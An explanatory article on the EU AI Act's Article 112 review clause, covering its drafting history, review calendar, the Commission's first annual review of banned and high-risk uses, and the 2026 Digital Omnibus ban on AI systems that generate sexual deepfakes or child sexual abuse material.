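# Reviews of the EU AI Act under Article 112: the annual check of banned and high-risk uses, and the evaluations due from 2028

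## What Article 112 requires, and when

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but many of its rules apply only from later dates. Article 112 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to keep the law under review. Every year the Commission must consider whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing, and between 2028 and 2031 it must also carry out a series of wider evaluations.

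The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first report under the annual duty, sets out the Act's four categories of AI systems. Article 5 bans practices with an unacceptable risk, such as emotion recognition at work or in schools (with medical and safety exceptions). High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet requirements such as data quality and human oversight. Some are safety components of products that EU product law already regulates, and the rest are stand-alone systems whose use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It lists specific use cases under each area, such as software that filters job applications. The third category is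 systems with transparency duties under Article 50, which require that people know they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. The fourth is all other systems, which the Act leaves largely unregulated.

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral, have their own chapter in the Act. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" that amended the Act in July 2026, also gives the Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

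### From Article 84 to Article 112

The review clause began as Article 84 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It required the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III needed amending, and to publish a general evaluation three years after the law started to apply and every four years after that. The annual check did not cover the bans in Article 5, and the Commission did not have to show anyone the result. The proposal set no time limit on the Commission's power to amend Annex III by delegated act, which lets the Commission itself change parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects.

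The governments made the check less frequent and limited how long it would last. A French draft of 3 May 2022, the Council of the European Union's *Texte de compromis de la présidence* (2022), reduced it to once every 24 months, required the Commission to present its findings to Parliament and the Council, and replaced the unlimited delegation with renewable five-year terms. Under the draft, the checks would run "until the end of the period of the delegation of power", a phrase that still determines how long the duty lasts. The Council of the European Union (2022) kept all this in its general approach, the position it took into the negotiations, and still did not include Article 5 in the check.

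The European Parliament, by contrast, adopted 19 amendments to Article 84 in June 2023. They restored the yearly review and widened it to cover Annex III (including its area headings), the bans in Article 5, and the list of systems with transparency duties. Parliament also wanted an evaluation of the AI Office, a method for assessing risk, and a later assessment of enforcement that could lead to a proposal for a new EU agency. Its text on the five-year delegation was almost identical to the Council's.

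Algolia's *Article 84* is a searchable copy of the compromise clause. The negotiators kept the annual check for Annex III and Article 5, attached the Council's expiry phrase to it, and moved the review of area headings and the transparency list to a report every four years. They also added a report on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose AI models, which neither side's version had included.

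The final Act left out several of Parliament's requests, including reports on investment in AI and on the competitiveness of the European AI sector, and a duty to consult stakeholders and attach the results. Seen from 2026, the most striking omission is a review of "the legal regime governing foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls GPAI models. The general evaluation covers the whole Act, including the GPAI chapter, but Article 112 does not require the Commission to examine that chapter separately.

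The European Parliament (2024) adopted the agreed text on 13 March 2024. In the final numbering the clause became Article 112, with thirteen paragraphs.

### The calendar

The fixed dates are measured from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but did not change Article 112, so the dates still apply. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 112*, the text on its help site for the Act, and the dates of later rounds are calculated from the intervals given there.

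| Due | Paragraph | What the Commission must assess | Recurrence | Recipients | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year after 1 August 2024 | 1 | Need to amend Annex III and the bans in Article 5 | Yearly, until the delegation of power ends | Parliament, Council | No |
| 2 August 2028 | 2 | Annex III area headings; the Article 50 transparency list; supervision and governance | Every four years (next 2032) | Parliament, Council | No |
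| 2 August 2028 | 5 | How the AI Office works, and whether it needs more powers or resources | Once | Parliament, Council | No |
| 2 August 2028 | 6 | Progress on standards for energy-efficient GPAI models, and any need for binding measures | Every four years (next 2032) | Parliament, Council | Yes |
| 2 August 2028 | 7 | Effect of voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk | Every three years (next 2031) | None named | No |
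| 2 August 2029 | 3 | The Act as a whole, including the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency | Every four years (next 2033) | Parliament, Council | Yes |
| 2 August 2031 | 13 | Enforcement in the first years of application | Once | Parliament, Council, European Economic and Social Committee | No |

The European Economic and Social Committee is an advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups. "No" in the last column means only that Article 112 does not require publication, though the first annual report is public.

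Paragraph 4 lists topics that the paragraph 2 report must cover: the money, equipment and staff of national authorities, the fines that member states have imposed, the technical standards adopted in support of the Act, and the number of companies entering the market, including how many are small or medium-sized. In the 2021 proposal, the points on resources and fines belonged to the general evaluation. The negotiators then moved that evaluation to a new paragraph but left the old paragraph number in the cross-reference, so this information is due in 2028, a year before the full evaluation, where it would most obviously be used. This looks more like a drafting accident than a deliberate choice.

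Article 112 sets no calendar date for the annual check, which is due "once a year following the entry into force" of the Act. The first year ended on 1 August 2025, but Article 112 formally applies only from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs an annotated copy of the law, points out. The Commission adopted its first annual report on 20 May 2026, before the article applied but more than nine months after the first year ended. It had gathered its evidence by the end of that year, and paragraph 1 sets no deadline for handing over the findings.

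### Use cases, area headings and bans

Article 7 allows the Commission itself to change the use cases in Annex III by delegated act. It can add or modify a use if the system's purpose falls within one of the eight existing areas and the risk of harm is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To compare risks, the Commission must consider criteria such as the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the nature of the data it processes and the harm it has done or could do. To delete a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three.

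The Commission cannot use this power to add a new area heading, because Article 7 covers only systems within the existing areas. For example, it could add a risky new kind of staff-management software by delegated act, because employment is already a heading. An equally risky system for livestock farming would not fit under any heading, so the Commission would have to propose an amendment to the Act, which Parliament and the Council would negotiate and adopt like any other law.

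Changing the bans also requires legislation, so if the European Commission finds a gap in Article 5 during its annual assessment, it can only report the gap and consider making a proposal. The Act has no explicit criteria for adding a ban, unlike those Article 7 sets for adding high-risk use cases, so the Commission had to derive its own from the purpose of the law.

These powers explain the split between the yearly check and the 2028 report. For Annex III, the Commission reviews every year what it can change within months, and every four years what needs a full legislative procedure. Paragraph 2 puts the extension of headings and the addition of new ones in the 2028 report, and for that reason the Commission left them out of its first annual report. Paragraph 1 would otherwise be wide enough to cover them, since it refers simply to "the list set out in Annex III".

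Article 5 is an exception to this pattern. Changing its list of bans requires legislation, just as adding a new heading does, yet the list is reviewed every year. This is a result of the negotiations. Parliament wanted everything reviewed annually, and the bans were the part of its addition that stayed in the annual check.

### Who does the work

The Commission must carry out the reviews. The AI Office must "undertake to develop an objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels and for deciding which new systems belong in Annex III, in Article 5 or on the transparency list.

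That wording has barely changed since Parliament's amendments of 2023. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, recorded at the time that Parliament proposed an independent EU office, and the annual check was to follow a recommendation from that office. The final Act instead makes the Office part of the Commission, so the method meant to keep the reviews objective comes from inside the institution that conducts them. In 2028, the Commission will also have to judge whether one of its own departments has enough power and money.

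The member states, their national authorities and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives that advises the Commission, must give the Commission information on request and without undue delay. The Commission must take into account the positions of the Board, Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources", but is free to disagree with them. Paragraph 10 requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary", and the Commission decides when they are. For products such as cars, aircraft and, since the Digital Omnibus, machinery, any amendment must also respect the sector's own rules and authorities.

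### How long the annual duty lasts

Under Article 97, the Commission's delegated power to amend Annex III lasts five years from 1 August 2024, so the first term ends on 1 August 2029. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before then, by 1 November 2028. The power renews automatically for another five years, to 1 August 2034, unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the first term ends, by 1 May 2029.

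Whether the annual duty renews along with the delegation depends on how one reads the Council's phrase from 2022. The better reading is that it does, so if nobody objects to extending the delegation, the annual assessments should continue after 2029. The yearly look at Annex III exists so that the Commission knows when to use its Article 7 power, and it would be odd for the Commission to keep the power and drop the check. A literal reader could still argue that "the period" is the first five years and that the duty stops in 2029, since Article 97 itself refers to the end of "each period".

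The Digital Omnibus has made the phrase a little harder to apply. It gave the Commission two further powers, to limit the Act's requirements where product law already offers equal protection and to update the codes that define what certification bodies may assess. Both powers last five years from 27 July 2026. Article 97 now contains two terms with different end dates, and Article 112(1) does not specify which one applies. Only the older term covers Article 7, so 2029 is still the sensible date.

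The expiry phrase ties the yearly check of the bans to the Commission's Article 7 power, even though the Commission never had a delegated power over the bans. When the Council wrote the phrase, the clause covered only lists that the Commission could amend by delegated act. Parliament added Article 5 without any expiry date, and the final text combined the two versions. Either Parliament or the Council can revoke the Article 7 power at any time or oppose its renewal in 2029. If either did so, the yearly check of the bans would end too, and their only scheduled review would be the general evaluation, every four years from 2029.

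## The first annual review, 2025 to 2026: how it was done

The Commission took its first deadline to be 2 August 2025, and gave that date in the questionnaire for a consultation that summer. *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025) is structured around that questionnaire and gives the answers of Access Now, a digital rights organisation. The Commission adopted the report on 20 May 2026, nine and a half months late.

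In the spring of 2025 the AI Office was busy with general-purpose AI models, whose rules were to take effect that August. The minutes of the AI Board's 24 March meeting, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), list the office's upcoming work under the Act, including a code of practice, guidelines and a template for these models, guidelines on high-risk systems and two advisory bodies, but no annual review. Three months later Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the Commission had moved the review to the autumn because the rules for general-purpose models were more urgent. With more than three weeks of the consultation left, Bertuzzi also reported that the review would probably point to trends and not propose major changes.

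No report came that autumn. In January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) called for a ban on AI "nudity apps", and MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) noted that the Commission had missed its deadline for reviewing the Act's existing bans. In a March letter to the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, the Commission promised the review for April, according to *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026) quotes a reply to MEPs from the same week, in which the Commission said it had examined whether the Act's bans would cover such systems "and concluded that they would not". The Commission had therefore reached this conclusion about ten weeks before it adopted the report.

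Parts of the report seem older than its date. The European Commission wrote that a more substantive evaluation of the bans would be possible only once they had applied for at least a year, but by 20 May 2026 they had applied for more than fifteen months. In a footnote, it described the postponement of the high-risk rules as still under negotiation, but the negotiators had reached a political agreement on 7 May, according to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a notice on a Portuguese government site. The latest document cited in the report is from 19 November 2025, so the Commission probably wrote most of the text around the turn of the year. It did not mention the missed deadline or explain the delay.

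### The test for a new ban

The European Commission derived its criteria for new bans from two passages of the Act. Recital 28, in the Act's preamble, explains that the banned practices are especially harmful and abusive because they contradict EU values and the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 5(8) leaves bans in other EU laws untouched, and from this the Commission inferred that the Act's own bans are mainly there to fill gaps. It settled on "at least" two conditions, and a practice must meet both:

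1. The practice is new or emerging, it undermines EU values or Charter rights, and no existing ban covers it.
2. A regulatory gap remains despite other EU law.

The 2025 questionnaire already included both conditions, in a slightly stricter form. It asked for practices that other EU legislation did not address at all. In the report, the Commission accepted that a gap can remain even where another law applies, because laws differ in how they approach a problem and in their means of enforcement.

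That leaves a lot to judgement. Agence Europe reported in *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, thought existing laws were sufficient to ensure a degree of compliance, starting with the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms). The Commission's report nevertheless identified a potential gap concerning sexual deepfakes.

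To support a ban on a system that is already high-risk, the Commission in practice also required empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. Some respondents wanted a ban on emotion recognition in migration control, which the Act currently treats as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need for one because it had no such evidence. Nobody could have had it, because the high-risk rules did not apply yet. This is a fair reason to wait, but it also means that a use already in Annex III has little chance of being banned until those rules have applied for some time.

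### The test for a high-risk use

For Annex III the Commission could rely on the conditions in Article 7. The text of *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu has eleven criteria for comparing a system's risk with that of the uses already listed. Besides the system's purpose, spread, data and harm, they include:

- how far the system acts on its own, and whether a human can override it
- whether the people affected can realistically opt out of the result
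- how much power the system's user has over them
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- how large and how likely the benefits are
- whether EU law already offers redress or prevents the harm

Article 7 does not weight these criteria, and the European Commission claimed "a certain margin of discretion" in applying them. It described the threshold as a "demonstrable and comparable risk", for which novelty or public concern alone is not enough. Public concern still counts, because one criterion is whether a system has given rise to "significant concerns", as shown for example by reports or documented allegations to national authorities.

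Article 7 also doesn't specify which of the systems already in Annex III a proposed use should be compared with. The Commission compared cameras that detect traffic offences with the other law enforcement uses in the annex. It found the cameras less risky, mainly because traffic offences are typically administrative and have less intrusive consequences than criminal offences. Comparing the cameras with the least risky use anywhere in the annex could have set a lower bar for adding them.

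Article 7 allows a use to be removed only if the system no longer poses "any significant risks", which is a stricter test than in the Commission's summary, where the Commission wrote only of a high risk. The difference has not mattered so far, since most respondents did not ask for removals.

There is no equivalent test for removing a ban, but the questionnaire asked whether other EU laws had made any of the bans unnecessary. Access Now objected to the question, arguing that bans exist to prevent harm and that removing them on this ground would weaken the Act's ability to do so.

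### What the governments were asked

The AI Office put its questions to the member states through four subgroups of the AI Board. The subgroups on prohibitions and on financial services met on 13 May 2025, the one on high-risk systems on 16 May, and the one on law enforcement and security on 5 June. Member states could answer in the meetings or in writing.

Most of the member states present in the prohibitions subgroup saw no need to change Article 5, and nine confirmed this by email. "Many" of those present also saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. The European Commission did not report how many of the 27 member states attended. One state suggested a further ban, and two raised particular uses for Annex III.

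The governments' main reason was that it was too early to tell. The bans had applied for only a few months, nobody was enforcing them yet, and several countries still had to designate enforcement authorities. The governments therefore had little to report, so their answers are weak evidence that the lists are right. The last subgroup meeting also took place the day before the public consultation opened, so the governments could not respond to stakeholders' submissions in these meetings. At the Board's March meeting, several members had asked for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods, according to the European Commission's minutes.

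### The consultation

The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025, in English only. Its main purpose was to collect material for guidelines on high-risk systems, and the last of its five sections covered the annual review. Five of the 54 numbered questions were about changes to the two lists.

The European Commission received 547 responses, 409 from organisations and 138 from individuals. Companies sent 150 of them, associations 93 and civil society organisations 56. Another 81 came from organisations that described themselves as "other", and the remaining 29 from research institutes, universities, think tanks and consumer groups. The largest groups of individuals were independent experts (35), providers of AI systems (34) and academics (28).

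Just over 10% of respondents (roughly 55 to 60) proposed new bans, and about 20% (around 110) wanted additions or other changes to Annex III. The Commission described the rest as a "significant" or "substantial" number who found the lists sufficient, but according to the footnotes, this group included everyone who had not commented on the question.

This is hard to defend, because the Commission asked respondents for concrete examples of systems to add and whether any entries needed to be changed or removed, not whether the lists were sufficient. Respondents could also choose which sections to answer, and ticked in advance the ones that interested them. A medical device company that responded only about product rules would have counted as satisfied with the bans. The Commission did not report how many respondents answered the last section. If half of the 547 did, for example, more than 20%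 of them would have wanted new bans and about 40% would have wanted changes to Annex III.

The counting matters more for the impression it gives than for the outcome, because the Commission assessed the suggestions against its two tests and did not treat the consultation as a vote. An open call for examples is a sensible way to collect candidates.

But the format made it difficult to argue properly for a candidate. Respondents had 3,000 characters to name the practices they wanted to ban, show the harm and explain why other EU law did not deal with it. Access Now proposed five additions, including bans on location-based predictive policing and on retrospective biometric identification. It gave examples or evidence of harm for several of them but did not explain why other EU laws were inadequate, which was half of the Commission's test. In an earlier answer about companies in the AI supply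 chain, it also complained that the questionnaire was skewed towards economic actors.

### Sorting 3,791 incidents

The third source was the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The monitor uses AI to collect cases from public sources, mostly news reports. The European Commission took all 3,791 incidents reported between 1 January 2024, just after negotiations on the Act ended, and 31 May 2025. It also consulted the AI Risk Repository of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mainly to design its method of analysis.

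It sorted the incidents into six categories and then studied two in detail: cases that might concern Article 5 and cases that might concern Annex III. The Commission published only rounded shares, so the numbers below are approximations calculated from those shares.

| Group | Share given by the Commission | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | Just under 1,900 |
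| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles | About 10% | 380 |
| Covered by transparency duties, or hypothetical risks | None (the remainder is 10% or slightly more) | 380 or more |
| Studied further for Article 5 | Two thirds of about 30% | 760 |
| Studied further for Annex III | One third of about 30% | 380 |

The largest group combines military uses, which are outside the Act, with privacy violations and copyright disputes, which the Commission set aside because other EU laws deal with them. Whether other laws are sufficient is the second condition of the test for a new ban. The Commission decided this for the privacy and copyright incidents at the first sorting, before it had studied any case in detail.

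The Commission set aside another 10% or more because it expected the product rules and transparency duties to reduce the harm once they applied. That prediction may prove right, but nobody had yet tested the rules. The Commission also left out hypothetical risks and looked only at harm that had occurred or had been reasonably likely to occur. This is understandable for an exercise meant to provide evidence, although Article 7 also requires the Commission to consider the potential extent of harm.

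In the second step, the Commission checked whether the roughly 1,140 remaining incidents fell under an existing ban or a listed use. Some did, and for others there was too little information to decide. A "considerable number" in each group were not clearly covered, and the Commission drew the subjects it marked for attention from these.

The Commission warned that the database is incomplete and unverified, that many incidents happened outside Europe, and that the summaries are often too short to classify a case with confidence. Because the summaries were so short, it used expressions such as "substantial part" instead of exact proportions. This avoids false precision, but it also prevents anyone else from checking the result. Readers cannot tell how many of the roughly 760 incidents involved sexual deepfakes and how many involved fraud. The Commission could have published its counts with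 a separate category for unclear cases.

News coverage probably skews the figures too. A fake video of a politician is likely to reach the press, while a job applicant rejected by software may never learn that software was involved. Many Annex III uses are similarly hard to see, so the two-to-one ratio between the groups does not show that banned or nearly banned practices cause more harm.

Even so, the incidents were a useful addition. The Commission made sexual deepfakes its main finding, but recorded no member state raising them in the subgroups. Stakeholders did raise them, and they also appeared in the incident database. If the Commission had asked only governments, it might have missed the subject.

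### How old the evidence was

When the Commission adopted the report, the governments' answers and the newest incidents were almost a year old, and the consultation had closed ten months earlier. The Commission said it had set the cutoff at 31 May 2025 to leave enough time for analysis. This would have made sense for a report due in August 2025, but the Commission did not move the cutoff when the report was delayed until the following spring. Its data therefore ended more than seven months before the MEPs' letter of January 2026.

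The Commission also named the lack of guidelines on high-risk classification as a limitation. Without them, it could not always determine whether Annex III already covered the uses that governments and stakeholders had raised. The Act required the Commission to provide these guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, in May (ITPro, *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*).

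## What the first review concluded, and the ban on sexual deepfake systems

In its first annual report, the European Commission proposed no change to the lists of banned uses (Article 5) and high-risk uses (Annex III). It found no use to add to Annex III yet. It found one "potential regulatory gap" in Article 5, concerning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. Parliament and the Council had agreed to close that gap before the Commission adopted the report. The Commission also marked about a dozen other subjects for monitoring.

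The result is close to what the governments had asked for, since most of them saw no need to amend either list so soon. The few changes they suggested were a ban on AI for making or spreading malware, and high-risk status for therapy chatbots, personalised learning software and systems that help authorities decide on driving licences, firearms licences or permits for explosives. In the consultation, just over 10% of respondents had proposed new bans and around 20% had proposed changes to Annex III. The Commission thought the Act already dealt with many of these proposals. Others, such as those on voice clones in consumer apps and AI-generated personas for political messaging, did not meet the Commission's threshold for a ban.

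### Chatbots, cameras and emotion recognition

One member state asked whether therapy chatbots should be high-risk, and stakeholders repeatedly raised both these and AI companions. According to the Commission, the rules that apply depend on what the chatbot does. If a company markets it as a treatment for a mental health condition, it is probably a medical device and has to meet the EU's rules for those. If it manipulates its users or exploits their vulnerabilities, it may fall under the existing bans. If it recognises emotions, it is high-risk under the biometrics heading. Most "wellbeing" chatbots that offer emotional support but do none of these things fit no entry in Annex III, so the main duty under the AI Act is to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

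The Commission decided to monitor these chatbots "in the coming years". It did not say whether they are as risky as the uses already in Annex III, which is the test in Article 7. It did apply that test to self-taught learning software, and concluded that the risk was lower in most cases. The Commission also did not say whether it could add the chatbots by delegated act. None of the eight area headings obviously covers emotional support from a private company, although "essential private services" comes closest.

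Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI regulation and standards, picked out this part of the report as the most revealing. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, points to documented deaths in Europe and to the largest data protection case against an AI company in EU history. Smith slightly overstates the gap by placing these chatbots entirely outside the high-risk rules, which do cover those that recognise emotions. But it is fair to criticise the Commission for asking for more evidence without discussing the existing evidence of harm. The Commission also expects to learn more once the high-risk rules apply, though they will not cover most of these chatbots.

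The Commission reached a clearer conclusion on cameras. It found that cameras tracking crowd density at public events, like traffic-offence cameras, pose less risk than the law enforcement uses in Annex III. It reasoned that crowd cameras serve safety and have no direct effect on fundamental rights. That is plausible for a system counting people at a concert, but at a demonstration the same system might discourage people from attending. The Commission did not consider this possibility in the single footnote it gave to both kinds of camera. Neither kind is on the monitoring list. Annex III already covers cameras that identify people by their faces, because it includes remote biometric identification.

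Emotion recognition in migration control went on the list. It remains high-risk, with a duty to inform the people exposed to it, until there is evidence that the high-risk rules are not enough. The Digital Omnibus postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, so nobody can start collecting that evidence before then.

### The rest of the monitoring list

The table lists the other subjects the European Commission flagged. "Dark patterns" are interface designs that trick or pressure users into choices they would not otherwise make.

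| Subject | Raised by | Rules that may already apply | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or spreading malware | One member state | EU cybersecurity and cybercrime law | Whether those laws are enough |
| Scams and financial fraud | Stakeholders, incident data | Article 5(1)(a) and (b), if the AI system plausibly causes significant financial harm | How member states interpret "significant" |
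| Dark patterns and addictive design | Stakeholders | Article 5(1)(a) and (b) in the worst cases; consumer law; Digital Services Act | Whether these laws keep up |
| Licences and permits from public authorities | One member state | None named | Whether the risk is high enough |
| Welfare benefits and social housing | Stakeholders | Annex III, point 5(a) | Whether the entry includes them, since it does not name them |
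| Tenant screening, access to telecoms and utilities | Stakeholders | Annex III, point 5(b), on creditworthiness | Whether the entry reaches that far |
| Motor, home, professional liability and disability insurance | Stakeholders | None named; point 5(c) is limited to life and health insurance | Whether to extend the entry |
| Decisions on evacuations and lockdowns | Stakeholders | None named; point 5(d) deals with emergency calls and dispatch | Whether to extend the entry |
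| Debt collection | Stakeholders | None named, though the headings for essential services or justice might fit | How common it is, and the harm to vulnerable consumers |
| Critical infrastructure systems that are not safety components | Stakeholders | None named; point 2 covers safety components only | How common they are, and what harm they do |
| Political disinformation | Incident data | Article 50; Article 5(1)(a) and (b) in some cases; Digital Services Act; political advertising law | Whether the entry on influencing elections covers it |

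A future amendment is most likely to come from the four rows on point 5 of Annex III, which deals with essential services. The Commission promised to gather data on actual harm in those areas and accepted that the results could justify changing the entries or even the heading.

The Commission found "scant evidence" for giving high-risk status to tools that assess applications for public licences or permits. Seven weeks later, Parliament and the Council wrote in recital 9 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, that bias in such tools can restrict people's rights. They used this as a reason to let more organisations process sensitive data to detect bias, but did not make the tools high-risk.

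The Commission did not specifically respond to some civil society proposals, including Access Now's proposed bans on predictive policing and retrospective biometric identification. Neither subject is on the list.

### What the draft guidelines settled

The Commission left several of these questions to its guidelines on high-risk classification, which the report described as still in preparation. It had published a draft of them on 19 May 2026, the day before it adopted the report. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June, and there is no formal timetable for the final version, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The final version will not be binding, and the Commission notes in the general part of the draft that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

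Guidelines also cannot add entries to Annex III; they can only explain the scope of the existing ones. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do this quite clearly for some of the flagged subjects. A system that assesses or ranks applicants for social housing, or for unemployment benefits, sickness benefits or other forms of social security, is high-risk if it is used by a public authority or a private body acting on its behalf.

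The draft also gives creditworthiness a broad meaning, which includes a person's ability and willingness to pay for services as well as to repay a loan. Companies outside banking may assess it too. This probably covers AI systems that decide whether someone can have a phone or electricity contract, if the decision depends on ability to pay. It probably also covers systems that check whether a tenant can afford the rent, but probably not those that screen tenants by criminal record, so the draft answers only part of what stakeholders asked.

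The compliance software company Modulos reads the draft as including long-term care insurance, personal pensions and credit life insurance. It concludes that the rules cover more in this and several other sectors than the wording of Annex III first suggested. Motor and home insurance are still excluded, because the entry names only life and health insurance. The Commission kept to a narrow reading for critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a system counts as a safety component if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Most of the broader reliability and continuity systems that stakeholders had in mind would not qualify.

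The answer on political disinformation is harder to follow. Annex III lists systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The European Commission explains in the draft that this depends on the system's intended purpose, regardless of who uses it or whether the influence works. A system built to spread false stories about a candidate would seem to qualify. But the Commission describes election manipulation as an illegitimate activity covered by other EU laws, and the high-risk rules as a way to make legitimate systems safe. Its examples of high-risk systems are campaign chatbots that try to win over voters, tools for targeting political advertisements, and apps that recommend a party.

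There is some logic to this, because a foreign intelligence service won't register its disinformation system or document its data quality. But the result is awkward, because an honest campaign chatbot has to meet the high-risk requirements, while a disinformation system may fall outside them and is illegal under the AI Act only if it also meets the conditions of the bans on manipulation or exploitation. The Commission had promised in the report to clarify this point, and a final version of the guidelines would need to explain it better.

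### Why the old bans did not cover sexual deepfakes

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

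The European Commission concluded that neither ban applies to "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a nude one, because such systems "do not manipulate children and victims to engage them in harmful behaviour". The apps do cause harm, but the user knows what the app does and wants the result, and the person in the photo may never have used the app or even heard of it. The Commission thought the existing bans might cover scams such as a fake video call from a relative, because the call deceives the victim into sending money.

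This meets only one of the Commission's two conditions for a new ban. The review did not go through the other EU laws that might deal with sexual deepfakes, which may be why it called the gap "potential". EU directives already require member states to criminalise child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate deepfakes without consent, and the Digital Services Act has rules on removing illegal content.

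*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on deepfakes of MEPs, makes a good case that these laws are insufficient. They take effect only after the harm is done, and they depend on victims to find and report the images. The strictest duties apply to the largest platforms, but most of the material is on small sites, often outside the EU.

### How the ban became law

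In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and of children. In January 2026, 57 MEPs called for a ban on nudity apps. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, was already under negotiation and could include such a ban. On 11 March, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had told Sergey Lagodinsky by letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. By then, MEPs and governments were pushing to add an explicit ban to the Omnibus.

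The negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May, and the Commission adopted its report thirteen days later. Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The final act is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

The order of events shows that the report did not cause the ban, and Parliament and the Council do not refer to the report in the law. In recital 10 they cite Article 112(1), but only for the general point that Article 5 is to stay under review. They attribute the amendment to "technological and societal developments", including the widespread use of these systems. The Commission did not mention the agreed ban in its report.

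The work behind the report may have had some influence. Two months before the deal, the Commission's letter made it much harder for a government or company opposed to the ban to argue that Article 5 already covered the problem. But the campaign for a ban began before the letter and would probably have succeeded without it.

The review could have contributed more to the ban if the Commission had met its deadline, because the evidence it had by then already covered sexual deepfakes. A report in August 2025 would have identified the gap before the Grok scandal and in time for the Commission to include a ban in its Omnibus proposal. Instead, MEPs and governments had to add one during the negotiations.

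### What the new bans cover

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two points to Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit, freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law recognises a defence, for example when police investigate crimes or testers check whether a system complies with the ban.

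Almost any capable image generator could produce such material, so a ban without further conditions would have caught most of the market. A new paragraph 1a therefore limits it. Offering a system on the EU market is illegal in two situations:

1. The system is intended to generate or manipulate the prohibited material.
2. This outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

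A dedicated nudification app falls under the first condition. The second is aimed at general image generators and chatbots, whose providers can comply by building in safeguards. Recital 12 lists possible measures, including removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. It describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. That is more lenient than the article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. It is therefore uncertain how often a system may fail before it becomes illegal.

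Deployers, the people or organisations that use a system, break the ban only if their purpose is to generate or manipulate the prohibited material. Someone who generates an intimate image by accident does not break it, and neither does someone who uses a poorly protected system for other things. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A pupil who makes a nude picture of a classmate is therefore probably outside this ban, though criminal law may well apply, and the company behind the app would still be liable.

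Point (ba) covers only realistic depictions, which excludes cartoons, but a believable image of a real person counts even if the scene around them is absurd. Paragraph 1b allows changes to an existing intimate image, such as adjusting the brightness or replacing the background, if they do not expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity. Systems intended for making sexual images of real people with their consent can stay on the market. However, under recital 12 their providers should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent, which will be difficult for a service that accepts uploaded photos of anyone.

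### Enforcement and reactions

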